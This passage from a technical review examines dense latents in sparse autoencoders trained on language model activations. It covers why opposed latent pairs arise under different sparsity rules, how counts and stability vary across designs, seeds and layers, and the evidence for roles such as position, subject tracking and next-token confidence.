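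$$\varepsilon = \lambda\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

A downward latent would be worth activating on the tokens at the minimum only if their error $\varepsilon$ exceeded $\lambda$, which happens when $q$ is below one half.

Two latents are always enough, because latents that point the same way can take over one another's activity without changing the loss. Even a small cluster of extreme values, a case Dorrell considered, does not need its own latent. In a simulation with ten latents, only two ended up active, and their activations matched the predicted ones. An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute the optimal activations with opposite encoder weights for the two latents, so the theory explains the opposed encoder vectors as well as the opposed decoder vectors.

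In both examples, every latent in use is active on two tokens out of five, a density of 0.4. Dorrell's theory therefore allows a dense latent without a partner if its variable is at one extreme on most tokens. If most latents with a density above 0.3 have partners, most of the variables they encode must regularly vary to both sides of a typical value, rather than being absent most of the time. Pairing is less consistent at lower densities. For example, Sun and colleagues found a wide range of scores among latents that promote or suppress next tokens starting with a particular letter.

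The simulations use artificial numbers, but Dorrell also tested a more general optimality condition on a real SAE, trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For an exactly opposed pair, the condition requires that each latent sometimes reaches at least twice its average activation while the other is inactive, where the average includes tokens on which the latent is inactive. A latent always satisfies this if it is active on at most half of tokens and never on the same token as its partner. Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents, but most of these pairs were not opposed. The SAE is therefore consistent with a necessary condition for optimality, but the result does not specifically test the account of opposed pairs.

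### When only the number of active places counts

Dorrell's argument does not carry over directly to BatchTopK, which limits the number of nonzero activations, not their size. To represent the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a pair of opposed latents with a baseline of 0 needs four nonzero activations, and so does a single latent with a baseline of −2. If the reconstruction had to be exact, the pair would have no advantage.

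A pair can still help when the SAE does not have enough places to represent every value. The argument is an inference from the selection rule, and neither Dorrell nor Sun and colleagues make it. Suppose $x$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the SAE can afford an active place for $x$ on only some tokens. With a pair and a bias of 0, it can leave out the values closest to 0. These are the most common values and add the least error. With one upward latent, it has to leave out the lowest values, and the best it can do for those is to set the bias to their average. The remaining error follows from the formula for the bell curve:

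| Share of tokens with an active place | Variance left unexplained by a pair | Variance left unexplained by one latent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 47% |
| 50% | 7% | 18% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 4% |

If activations are limited to half of the tokens, the single latent leaves about two and a half times as much error as the pair. BatchTopK applies its limit to the whole batch, so an activation not used on a token with a middling value can be used on any other token where it reduces the error more.

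The same reasoning shows where the bias should be. Let $\mu$ be BatchTopK's multiplier, the price of an active place in squared error. If latents are available in both directions, each token costs either its squared error or the price of a place, whichever is smaller, so the best bias minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{(x-b)^2,\ \mu\}\big].$$

When $\mu$ is small, the minimum is near the most common value, which may be far from the median. For example, the values 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a median of 1. An L1 penalty favors a pair of latents starting from 1, whose average activation is 1, over a single latent starting from 0, whose average is 1.2. If only the number of places used matters and the reconstruction is exact, the single latent is better because it needs three places across the five values, a density of 0.6, while the pair needs four.

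So Dorrell's threshold of one half is specific to the L1 penalty. Under a rule that counts active latents, a variable is represented by two opposed latents if its values cluster somewhere in the middle of its range, and by a single latent if they cluster at one end. Sun and colleagues found opposed pairs in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, confirming that the pairs do not depend on one. They did not test BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAEs, so pairing in those designs is a prediction.

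In Matryoshka SAEs, both latents of a pair should probably be in the same early part of the dictionary because of the nested loss. If the first prefix contained only the upward latent, every early reconstruction would miss the variable on tokens where it is low. All prefixes share one bias, so the SAE could not correct this by using a different central value for each prefix.

### Allowing negative activations

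If non-negative activations cause the split, allowing negative ones should remove it. AbsoluteTopK allows them by keeping the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, so one latent can add $+3\mathbf{d}$ to the reconstruction on one token and $-3\mathbf{d}$ on another. Dorrell reports that Sun and colleagues tried AbsoluteTopK and that the opposed pairs disappeared. The June 2025 version of their paper does not include this test, and Dorrell describes it only briefly, without numbers.

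The result matches the theory's prediction, but it concerns only the pairing. A latent that replaces a pair has to be active whenever either member was. Two latents of density 0.3 that never overlap would become one latent of density 0.6, and the variable would take up as many active places as before. Allowing negative activations should therefore make individual latents denser, although it reduces the number of latents per variable. It could even create new dense latents, since two opposed latents of density 0.08 are each below the 0.1 threshold, but the single latent that replaced them would have a density of 0.16.

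Other work makes a similar case for ordinary interpretable features. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2026), in *AbsTopK*, propose the same selection rule. They argue that many concepts have two natural directions, such as positive and negative sentiment, and that a non-negative SAE either splits such a concept into two latents or loses one side of it. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that splitting doubles the number of latents used for each two-sided concept, and proposes a latent with one decoder direction and separate gates for positive and negative evidence. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes negative activations as doubling the dictionary's capacity without adding parameters.

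The constraint makes more sense for sparse features. Dorrell calls it a common but non-essential choice, reflecting the idea that each component contributes in only one direction. That suits a feature like Arabic script, which is either present or absent. But a quantity such as a token's position in its paragraph has no natural "absent" value. If an SAE encodes it with a pair of latents, the activations also lose information near the middle of its range, where both are inactive. Sun and colleagues therefore look for signals that track position in the projection of the residual stream onto the decoder vector, which keeps the middle values.

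### Latents active on more than half of tokens

In Dorrell's theory, no latent is active on more than half of the training tokens, because at most half of the values are above the median and at most half are below it. Dorrell says this matches a finding by Sun and colleagues that no dense latent has a density above 0.5.

The evidence for such a ceiling is weak. Sun and colleagues give a range of 10% to 50% for dense latents in their introduction, but they later mention studies that found latents active on more than 50% of tokens. The density axis in their plot for a JumpReLU SAE on layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B runs up to 1, while the axes for their TopK SAEs are labelled only up to 0.6. We can infer little about individual latents from an axis range, but *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports latents active on more than 90% of tokens, clearly above the ceiling.

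These latents do not contradict the theory where it applies. Rules that count active places allow densities above 0.5, as the example with a density of 0.6 shows. The ceiling also depends on the bias being at the median of the data. When Dorrell ran an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small on activations from layer 10, one latent that had been active on 1% to 3% of tokens became active on 84% to 99%. This is an extreme case of a bias and dictionary that do not fit the data, since the SAE reconstructed the layer 10 activations very poorly.

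A weaker limit applies to any two latents that are never active together. Their densities add up to at most 1, so only one of them can exceed 0.5. If one has a density of 0.9, the other can have a density of at most 0.1, too low to count as dense under the usual definition. A search among only dense latents would miss this pair, so it matters that the score compares each latent with every other one.

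### Several dense variables at once

The residual stream may carry many dense variables on the same token. Dorrell extends the theory to several dimensions, again with an L1 penalty and $\lambda$ close to zero. The best bias is then the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. The ideal dictionary has one latent for each ray that starts at the bias and contains data. In one dimension there are at most two such rays, which gives the opposed pair. In a test on two-dimensional data shaped like a cross, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm.

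The ceiling of one half also holds in this ideal case. When the bias is at the geometric median, the unit vectors pointing from it to the data points cancel out, except for the effect of any points at the median itself. If more than half of the vectors pointed in the same direction, the rest could not cancel them.

Most data do not lie on a few rays. If two dense variables form a round cloud, every direction contains data, and the ideal dictionary would have a latent for each, but real dictionaries have fewer. Two pairs at right angles can represent every point in the cloud, but their total activation is on average $4/\pi$, or 1.27, times the point's distance from the bias. Four evenly spaced pairs reduce this factor to 1.05. If an SAE has more than two pairs for a two-dimensional dense subspace, the extra pairs may therefore only be reducing the L1 penalty, so the number of pairs does not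 reliably show how many variables the model has.

For a round cloud, rotating the two pairs also leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't favor latents that align with the model's own variables. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that dense latents are active together so often that a linear combination of the true directions would reconstruct the activations just as well. This freedom to rotate would also explain why SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but different latents within it, as *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports.

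In some cases the loss even favours the wrong directions. Suppose a model stores two independent variables, $u$ and $v$, in perpendicular directions, and each is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The data are then the four corners of a square, and the geometric median is its centre. If the pairs of latents are aligned with $u$ and $v$, every token activates two latents of strength 1, for a total of 2. If they are aligned with the diagonals, every token activates one latent of strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a total of 1.41. An L1 penalty would therefore favour the diagonals. Each latent would have a density of 0.25 and stand for a combination, such as "$u$ is positive and $v$ is negative", so no single latent would describe $u$.

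### Pairing and the competing explanations

An SAE needs two latents to encode a variable that takes both positive and negative values because latent activations cannot be negative, but this does not explain why there is such a variable to encode. A pair is useful to an SAE only if the model's activations vary in both directions along the pair's line on many tokens. The pairing is therefore evidence against the idea that dense latents are just noise left over from training, which would not explain why they have such precise partners.

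Opposed pairs do much less to separate the dense-signal explanation from the others. The low-rank explanation also predicts pairs, since a compact component with large variance would usually have values on both sides of its median. Even the feature-mixing explanation is compatible with them. In the earlier example, eight children are each present on 2% of tokens, and their shared parent direction is at zero on 85% of tokens, so it gets a single latent under Dorrell's rule. With 35 such children, each still present on only 2% of tokens, at least one is present on more than half of tokens, so the median is no longer zero and the rule gives an opposed pair.

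To tell these cases apart, researchers need evidence about what the model does with the direction, or about what happens to sparse features when they remove it. For either purpose, it is better to analyze the pair than a single latent. Sun and colleagues do this in one experiment that removes directions from the residual stream. They test only one latent from each pair because its partner would give them the same direction.

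## How many dense latents trained autoencoders contain and how stable they are

An SAE with 16,000 latents can contain about a hundred dense ones, less than 1% of its dictionary. Exact counts are rare, and the available ones come from different models, sparsities and thresholds. Dense latents also outnumber dense directions, because an opposed pair counts as two latents but only one direction.

L0 puts an upper limit on any such count. If $N$ latents each have a density above $t$, together they add more than $Nt$ to L0, so

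$$N < \frac{L_0}{t}.$$

The densities of an SAE's latents sum to its L0, so an SAE with an L0 of 50 has fewer than 500 latents with density above 0.1, however large its dictionary. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with $k = 50$, aims for fewer than 2% of latents to exceed that density. In its SAEs with 32,768 latents, 500 would be 1.5%, so a finished SAE of that size meets the target automatically.

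When L0 is very high, the 0.1 threshold no longer picks out unusual latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained a standard ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Its L0 was about 1,290, which gives a mean density of 0.079, so a latent only slightly more active than average would count as dense.

### Counts for different designs

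Cunningham and Conerly compared four SAEs in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024):

| SAE | L0 | Latents above 0.01 | Latents above 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard, with an L1 penalty | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The table omits the model, layer and dictionary size, and its higher threshold is a tenth of the usual one, so many of the 261 latents may not be dense in the sense used here. Raising $k$ from 20 to 50, though, multiplies L0 by 2.5 and the number of latents above 0.01 by almost five. The TopK SAE with $k = 20$ also has several times as many of these latents as the Gated and standard SAEs, although its L0 is only about half as high. Sparsity alone cannot explain that difference, so the training rule must also affect the number of frequent latents. The size of the effect is uncertain because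 there are only four runs, and Anthropic's team asked readers to treat the post like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

Cunningham and Conerly also examined the most frequently active latents. A run with $k = 100$ had dozens of latents with activation frequencies above 0.1, most of which they could not interpret. Some runs with higher $k$ had several latents with frequencies between 0.2 and 0.5 and no clear explanation. They were less worried about a run with $k = 20$ and 256,000 latents on an 18-layer model, and concluded that training sparser SAEs was the best response.

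Lowering $k$ reduces the number of dense latents, but the signals they encoded may still be in the activations. An SAE with fewer active latents leaves more of the activation unexplained, so a signal that had its own latent at $k = 100$ could end up in the reconstruction error at $k = 20$.

### Gemma 2 2B layer by layer

The most complete survey of dense latents covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues used one JumpReLU SAE per layer, each trained on the residual stream with 16,384 latents, and measured the fraction of latents with activation frequencies above 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

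The fraction of dense latents hardly changes from layer 5 to layer 23 at any threshold, then rises in the last two layers. In layers 0 to 4 it spikes at the two lower thresholds only, mostly because of latents that respond to parts of speech. Sun and colleagues attribute these spikes to variation between training runs, because a real change in what the model represents should also appear at the 0.2 and 0.3 thresholds. This is plausible, but a latent for a part of speech could easily have a density between 0.1 and 0.2 because the words it responds to are that common. With a single SAE per layer, differences in L0 between the SAEs could also affect the counts.

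The final layer, layer 25, has about 105 dense latents, or 0.64% of the dictionary. The paper does not state this total, but it reports that 21 dense latents promote or suppress next tokens starting with a particular letter, and that these are 20% of all dense latents in the layer. A second set of percentages gives a total of about 120. About 0.4% of the latents, or 66, point substantially towards directions that have little direct effect on the predicted token. Three quarters of those 66 are dense, and these dense latents make up 40% of all dense latents in the layer. The two estimates agree within the rounding of the percentages.

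On average, more than ten of the 105 latents with densities over 0.1 are active on each token. The letter latents are dense only in the final layer, so they account for part of the rise in the number of dense latents at the end of the model.

### BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs

There are almost no published counts of dense latents for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The closest is Oozeer and colleagues' comparison of BatchTopK with other selection methods.

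For Matryoshka SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues plot how often latents fire against their position in the dictionary, but do not count how many fire on more than 10% of tokens. The number of active latents they report for each group gives an upper limit. In the SAE with 36,864 latents, 22 of the first 2,304 are active per token, so fewer than 220 of them can be dense. Ten of the remaining latents are active per token, so fewer than 100 of those can be dense. These limits are loose, and the reported numbers are also consistent with there being no dense latents.

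A proper comparison could use existing SAEs. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024) describes a public collection with seven designs, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Each comes in three widths, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and six sparsities, with an L0 from about 20 to 640. The collection covers layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Someone could run all these SAEs on the same text and count the latents above 0.1.

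For now, most expectations about dense latents in BatchTopK SAEs have to come from results on TopK SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. Both explained about 89% of the variance, and the fraction of latents that recurred across random seeds was almost identical. Selecting latents across a batch therefore seems to change little about what the SAE learns, so TopK results on dense latents probably carry over. There is less reason to expect them to carry over to Matryoshka SAEs, because Matryoshka training changes the loss.

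### Persistence during training

Sun and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 or 32,768 latents on a billion tokens, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They found that the number of dense latents, those with an activation density above 0.1, settled within about 100,000 steps. They argue that such an early plateau reflects consistent structure in the residual stream rather than noise from late in training.

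One would also expect the early plateau from any high-variance component, whether it is a single signal or a mixture of several. Such a component contributes a lot to the squared error from the start, so training corrects for it first.

A steady count also does not mean that the same latents stay dense, since one could become less frequent while another takes its place. Ghosh and colleagues found that overall measures can settle well before individual latents do. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to the reference, but only 17% of latents closely matched one in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. These figures cover all latents, and nobody has published the same comparison for dense ones.

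### Persistence across random seeds

The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* provides the most direct evidence on stability across random seeds. It reports that the subspace spanned by the dense latents is robust to the seed, but the individual latents are not. Its abstract gives no numbers, so it is unclear how closely the subspaces from different seeds match.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how consistently latents in general reappear across seeds. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, that differed only in their initial weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The decoder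 vectors of the unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable ones, and the main directions of the space containing the unstable vectors were similar across seeds.

The workshop paper describes the same pattern for dense latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues suggest a mechanism that could apply to both. When several features share a small number of dimensions, different sets of latents can represent them about equally well, and the initial weights determine which set the SAE learns. But the unstable latents in GPT-2 are not dense. Their average density is 0.0018, compared with 0.0044 for the stable ones. They also span a large space, whose effective number of dimensions is about 60% of the whole residual stream. Two sets of vectors that each span that much would overlap considerably even if they were unrelated. A recurring dense subspace would be more surprising,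 because a hundred latents can span at most a hundred of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) seems to contradict the workshop paper. Paulo and Belrose trained nine TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M. They matched latents one to one and called a latent shared if both its encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to those of its match. SAEs from any two seeds shared only about 42% of their latents, but the latents that fired most often in the first SAE were shared with all eight others.

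The two results may both be right. Paulo and Belrose did not use a cut-off of 0.1, and they studied the output of one component instead of the residual stream. They also found many fairly frequent latents that were not shared. The geometry of the activations could matter too. If the activations form a round cloud, SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different axes for it. If one variable has a much larger variance than the rest, or the cloud has distinct arms, the loss is lower for particular directions and the same latents should recur. Only some of an SAE's dense latents may therefore be reproducible.

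### Persistence across width and sparsity

Sun and colleagues varied the width and L0 of JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, but tracked only the dense latents that lie close to the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Most layers have one pair of these latents, pointing in opposite directions. The pair was present at every width and sparsity they tried, and the number of such latents did not increase significantly.

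The total number of dense latents should rise with L0, as it did in Anthropic's runs. A higher $k$ also makes dictionaries less reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 80 in their TopK SAEs, the share of unstable latents rose from 5% to 12%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between seeds at higher $k$ and in wider dictionaries.

Comparisons between widths should use the number of dense latents, not their share of the dictionary, because the share falls as the dictionary grows even if the number stays the same. For example, 105 dense latents make up 0.64% of a dictionary of 16,384 but only 0.16% of one with 65,536. Doubling the width at a fixed L0 also halves the mean density, and *Llama Scope* reports that its wider SAEs have lower frequencies overall.

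### Persistence across layers

A signal that the model uses throughout its computation should occupy similar directions in many layers, because each layer adds to the same residual stream. Sun and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B by measuring the principal angles between the dense subspaces of every pair of layers, using latents with a density above 0.2. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each further angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. The angles are all 0° if the subspaces coincide and all 90° if they are orthogonal.

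The layers fall into three groups by median angle. Dense subspaces are similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, while those of the last few layers differ from all earlier ones. With a threshold of 0.1, the groups are the same but less distinct. For comparison, the subspaces spanned by 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents had median angles near 90° for every pair of layers.

All these SAEs may have started from the same initial weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that it had used a single random seed for the whole collection, and they warn that this can make SAEs from different layers look more alike than they otherwise would. The comparison with random latents would not reveal such an effect, since it rarely picks latents that started from the same weights. However, the shared seed does not seem to be responsible for the similarity.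 If it were, latents with the same number should have become dense in several layers, but no number occurs twice in Sun and colleagues' table of eleven opposed pairs of dense latents from layers 12 to 17.

### Two readings of a stable count

Dense latents that persist in all these ways are not accidents of one training run, but they could reflect either a property of the activations or a consistent bias of the training method. Both would recur equally reliably across runs that differ only in their seed, because those runs share their data, loss and selection rule.

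Feature mixing shows how this could happen. Suppose an SAE merges eight related sparse features into one latent with a density of 0.15, as in the earlier example. If merging lowers the loss, it can happen early in training and with every seed. The residual stream carries the eight features forward, so SAEs on neighbouring layers would merge them too. The dense latent would then persist across training, seeds and layers, even though the model has no dense signal beyond what the eight features share.

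Changing the dictionary width is a more informative test. A wider SAE has room to give each of the eight features its own latent. This usually takes one fewer active latent, so the dense latent should split, whereas a latent for a single dense signal has no separate features to split into. The pair near the first principal component survived changes in width, which is evidence against feature mixing for that pair, but researchers have not tracked the other dense latents in the same way. The test would work less well on a Matryoshka SAE, because its nested loss favors keeping a shared latent in the first prefix however wide the full dictionary is.

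## What dense latents respond to and what they do in the model

Dense latents could recur in every SAE and still play no part in what the model computes. Sun and colleagues looked for roles by testing the dense latents from their layer-by-layer survey of Gemma 2 2B against six possible classes:

| Class | Test for membership | Where it is common | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from a text boundary | Before layer 10 for sentences and paragraphs, all layers for the whole input | Correlation |
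| Context-binding | Over 75% of the changes that steering causes go the intended way | Middle layers | Intervention |
| Nullspace | Over 0.2 of the encoder vector's length lies in ten directions that hardly affect the output | Last layers | Geometry, plus an intervention on some |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most share a first character | Last layer | Weights |
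| Meaningful-word | Part of speech predicts its activity with an AUC above 0.75 | Early layers | Correlation |
| First principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that component | Most layers | Geometry |

A correlation shows what a latent responds to, but showing that the model uses the latent's direction requires an intervention, which means changing the model's activations and measuring the effect on its output. Sun and colleagues assign the few latents that pass two tests to the class whose test they trust more. They trust the last two tests in the table least.

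### Position in the text

To find position latents, Sun and colleagues projected the residual stream onto each dense latent's decoder vector, over 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how consistently this projection rises or falls with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the input. These distances stand for position in the sentence, paragraph and whole text.

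Full stops and newlines tend to occur together, so latents that correlate with one usually correlate with the other. To check whether a paragraph latent in layer 5 merely tracked the distance from the last newline character, Sun and colleagues inserted extra newlines as formatting. The latent still tracked the real paragraph breaks.

The threshold of 0.4 is lenient because a correlation of that size means position accounts for only 16% of the variation in rank. A latent can therefore pass while mostly responding to something else. Sun and colleagues also describe clear groups of outliers above the threshold, which are more convincing evidence than passing the threshold alone.

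They argue that the model needs position on every token, for example to judge whether a sentence is about to end. This is plausible, and position fits the dense-signal explanation well because every token has a position. But they did not change the position signal and measure the effect on predictions, so the evidence that the model uses these particular directions is indirect.

Position latents also appear in MolFormer, a transformer that reads molecules written as strings of characters. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, trained TopK SAEs on MolFormer and found many position latents in the early layers and fewer in later ones. One latent grows more active on carbon tokens towards the end of the string. Some of these latents respond to only one kind of token, so they need not be dense. The result therefore supports the existence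 of position signals more than it explains density.

### The current subject of a document

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long runs of tokens. When the text moves to another subject, the latent's opposed partner often becomes active instead. A pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair may act as a register that tracks the current subject, with the subjects it represents varying between documents.

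They tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it generates text:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent in the pair was active for at least five tokens in a row.
2. The model continued the text without steering.
3. It then continued the text twice more, once steered towards each latent. Each time, they removed the pair's subspace from the residual stream and added one latent's direction at twice the strength it had reached in that text.
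4. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each continuation was more like the first latent's phrases or the second's, or whether the answer was unclear.

The score is the fraction of changed judgements that changed in the intended direction. Sun and colleagues plotted pairs with at least 40 changes. If steering disturbed the text without favouring either subject, at most about half of the changes should be in the intended direction. A pair with 40 independent changes would then have less than a one in a thousand chance of scoring above 75%. One pair in layer 12 scored 76.5% and one in layer 13 scored 81.5%, so steering along these directions seems to change what the model writes about.

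For eleven high-scoring pairs in layers 12 to 17, Sun and colleagues compared judgements based on phrases from the same text with those based on phrases from other texts. The judge answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the phrases came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. An ordinary topic latent should produce fewer "unclear" judgements than this with phrases from other texts, because its phrases concern the same topic in every text.

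Part of the gap also arises simply because a continuation is about the same things as the text it continues. It will therefore resemble phrases from that text more than phrases from an unrelated one, whichever direction is used for steering. Steering along random directions with the same strength would show how much of the gap this explains, but Sun and colleagues do not report such a control.

They also acknowledge that the pairs could have a fixed meaning too abstract for the judge to recognise. The layer 12 examples would fit a distinction between background (casino facts and healthcare) and events (the search for a buyer and the press conference). Two documents are too few to decide between this reading and the register interpretation.

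Experiments in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* suggest why such latents might stay active for so long. The experiments used BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. After a latent activates, the residual stream remains unusually strong along its decoder vector for some tokens. This signal fades more slowly in natural documents than in text assembled from sentences of different documents, so it depends partly on the document staying on one subject. A latent whose activation threshold is below this lingering signal would stay active through long passages, and could therefore become dense. The experiments measured persistence rather than density, so they do not test this last step.

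### Confidence in the next token

The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Some directions in the residual stream hardly change any logit. Sun and colleagues find them with a singular value decomposition, which orders directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and use the last ten as an approximate nullspace. (A true nullspace would have no effect on the logits at all.)

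In layer 25, 40% of the dense latents meet the requirement for the nullspace class, but that requirement is fairly weak. An encoder vector with 0.2 of its length in the ten directions has only 4% of its squared length there. A random vector in 2,304 dimensions would typically have about 0.07 of its length in those directions, so 0.2 is still well above chance.

A direction that barely affects the logits by itself can still change the model's confidence. Just before the unembedding, Gemma 2 applies RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream by the root mean square of its coordinates. Split the residual stream into a part $\mathbf{c}$ that affects the logits and a perpendicular part $\mathbf{n}$ in the nullspace. Leaving out RMSNorm's learned weights, the logits are approximately

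$$\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\mathbf{W}_U\,\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{c}\|^2+\|\mathbf{n}\|^2}} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\mathbf{W}_U$ is the unembedding matrix. A larger $\mathbf{n}$ shrinks all the logits by the same factor. This makes the predicted probabilities more even, which raises their entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token.

For example, suppose only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 2. Their probabilities are 88% and 12%, and the entropy is 0.37 nats. If $\mathbf{n}$ grows enough to double the length of the whole vector, the logit difference falls to 1, the probabilities become 73% and 27%, and the entropy rises to 0.58 nats.

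If this mechanism is right, removing a nullspace direction that the model uses in this way should lower the entropy, and the effect should shrink if RMSNorm's scaling factor stays fixed. Sun and colleagues tested both predictions on 10,000 tokens by replacing the residual stream's component along a latent's decoder vector with the value from the decoder bias, then measuring the entropy of the model's predictions. Latent 14325 had a far larger effect than the others and than 50 randomly chosen latents. Removing its direction lowered the entropy, and freezing the scaling factor greatly reduced the change. The combined activation of this latent and its opposed partner also correlates strongly with the entropy.

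This is the best evidence that any dense latent has a specific function, because the intervention tests the proposed mechanism as well as the overall effect. But it covers few of the nullspace latents, since Sun and colleagues ablated only those with scores above 0.3, and ablating some of these had a negligible effect. They speculate that the rest may carry other internal signals, such as one for attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. So although 40% of dense latents point partly into the nullspace, a much smaller share is known to regulate confidence.

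### Initial letters and content words

Alphabet latents raise or lower the logits of many tokens with the same first letter. Sun and colleagues identified them from the weights alone, by multiplying each decoder vector by the unembedding matrix. They found 114 in layer 25, 21 of which are dense and make up 20% of the layer's dense latents. The latents for R and T both have a density of 0.16, and for each, 98 or 99 of the 100 most affected tokens begin with that letter. Others are narrower and much rarer, such as one for tokens that begin with "br", which has a density of 0.006.

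Only the final normalisation separates layer 25 from the unembedding, so the weights are good evidence of what an alphabet latent does to the output, but weaker evidence of when it is active. Far fewer than 16% of English words begin with R, so the R latent must often be active when the next word begins with another letter. It may respond whenever R is one of several possibilities or, if it lowers the logits, when the model has ruled out R.

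The meaningful-word latents are in the model's early layers. Sun and colleagues counted nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as "meaningful words", and tested how well a word being in this group predicts whether a latent is active. They used about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts in which every word has a part-of-speech label. Many dense latents in early layers reached an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

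With a yes-or-no predictor, the AUC is the average of two fractions: how many of the latent's active tokens are meaningful words, and how many of its inactive tokens are not. This makes 0.8 less impressive than it sounds. Suppose half of all tokens are meaningful words, and a latent is active on a fifth of tokens, all of them meaningful. Its AUC is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{0.5}{0.8}\right)\approx 0.81 ,$$

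although it is inactive on three fifths of meaningful words. Even a very rare latent for the names of rivers would score about 0.75. The test can therefore show that a latent mostly avoids words such as "the" and "in", but not that it represents meaningfulness. One of Sun and colleagues' own examples, a latent in layer 3, is selective for proper nouns.

### The first principal component and the decoder bias

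*Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* reported that dense latents align with principal directions of variance. In a later survey, Sun and colleagues found that this was only partly true of individual latents. Except for an opposed pair close to the first principal component, dense latents do not have a large share of their length in the top five principal components. The pair's activations are also hard to interpret, so the class it forms has a geometric description but no known function.

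Delisle and Tan trace the large variance to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early feed-forward layers produce them, and the model uses them to create attention sinks. A latent that was active on only those few tokens would not be dense, so the dense pair in Gemma 2 2B must also respond to smaller changes along this direction on ordinary tokens.

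This pair of latents may be unusual. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models and looked for latents with a squared cosine of at least 0.6 with the first principal component, a slightly stricter test than Sun and colleagues'. Gemma 2 2B had two, which recurred in every run. Four models had one, and five had none. SAEs often reconstruct the component from several dozen partly aligned latents, which differ almost completely between random seeds.

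Ablating these partly aligned latents can also mislead. Each contributes something outside the first component, and these unwanted contributions can cancel, so removing one latent from the reconstruction leaves the others' contributions uncancelled. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important latent's contribution that lay outside the first component. This alone caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent. A latent can therefore seem important to the model because it offsets other latents' unwanted contributions to the reconstruction. Sun and colleagues' entropy experiment avoids this problem because it changes the model's residual stream directly rather than using the SAE's reconstruction.

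Dense latents close to the line of the decoder bias have no class of their own. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports that dense latents are unusually similar to the bias, but this similarity does not show what the model uses the latents' directions for.

### The unexplained remainder

Overall, Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents they studied. Coverage is better in layer 25, where nullspace and alphabet latents together could account for up to 60% of the dense latents if no latent belongs to both classes. Coverage in at least some other layers must therefore be considerably lower.

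A latent counts as "explained" here if it passed one of the tests, which is a low standard for some classes. Far fewer latents would count if the standard required an intervention showing that the model uses the latent's direction. Those would include a few nullspace latents and some context-binding pairs.

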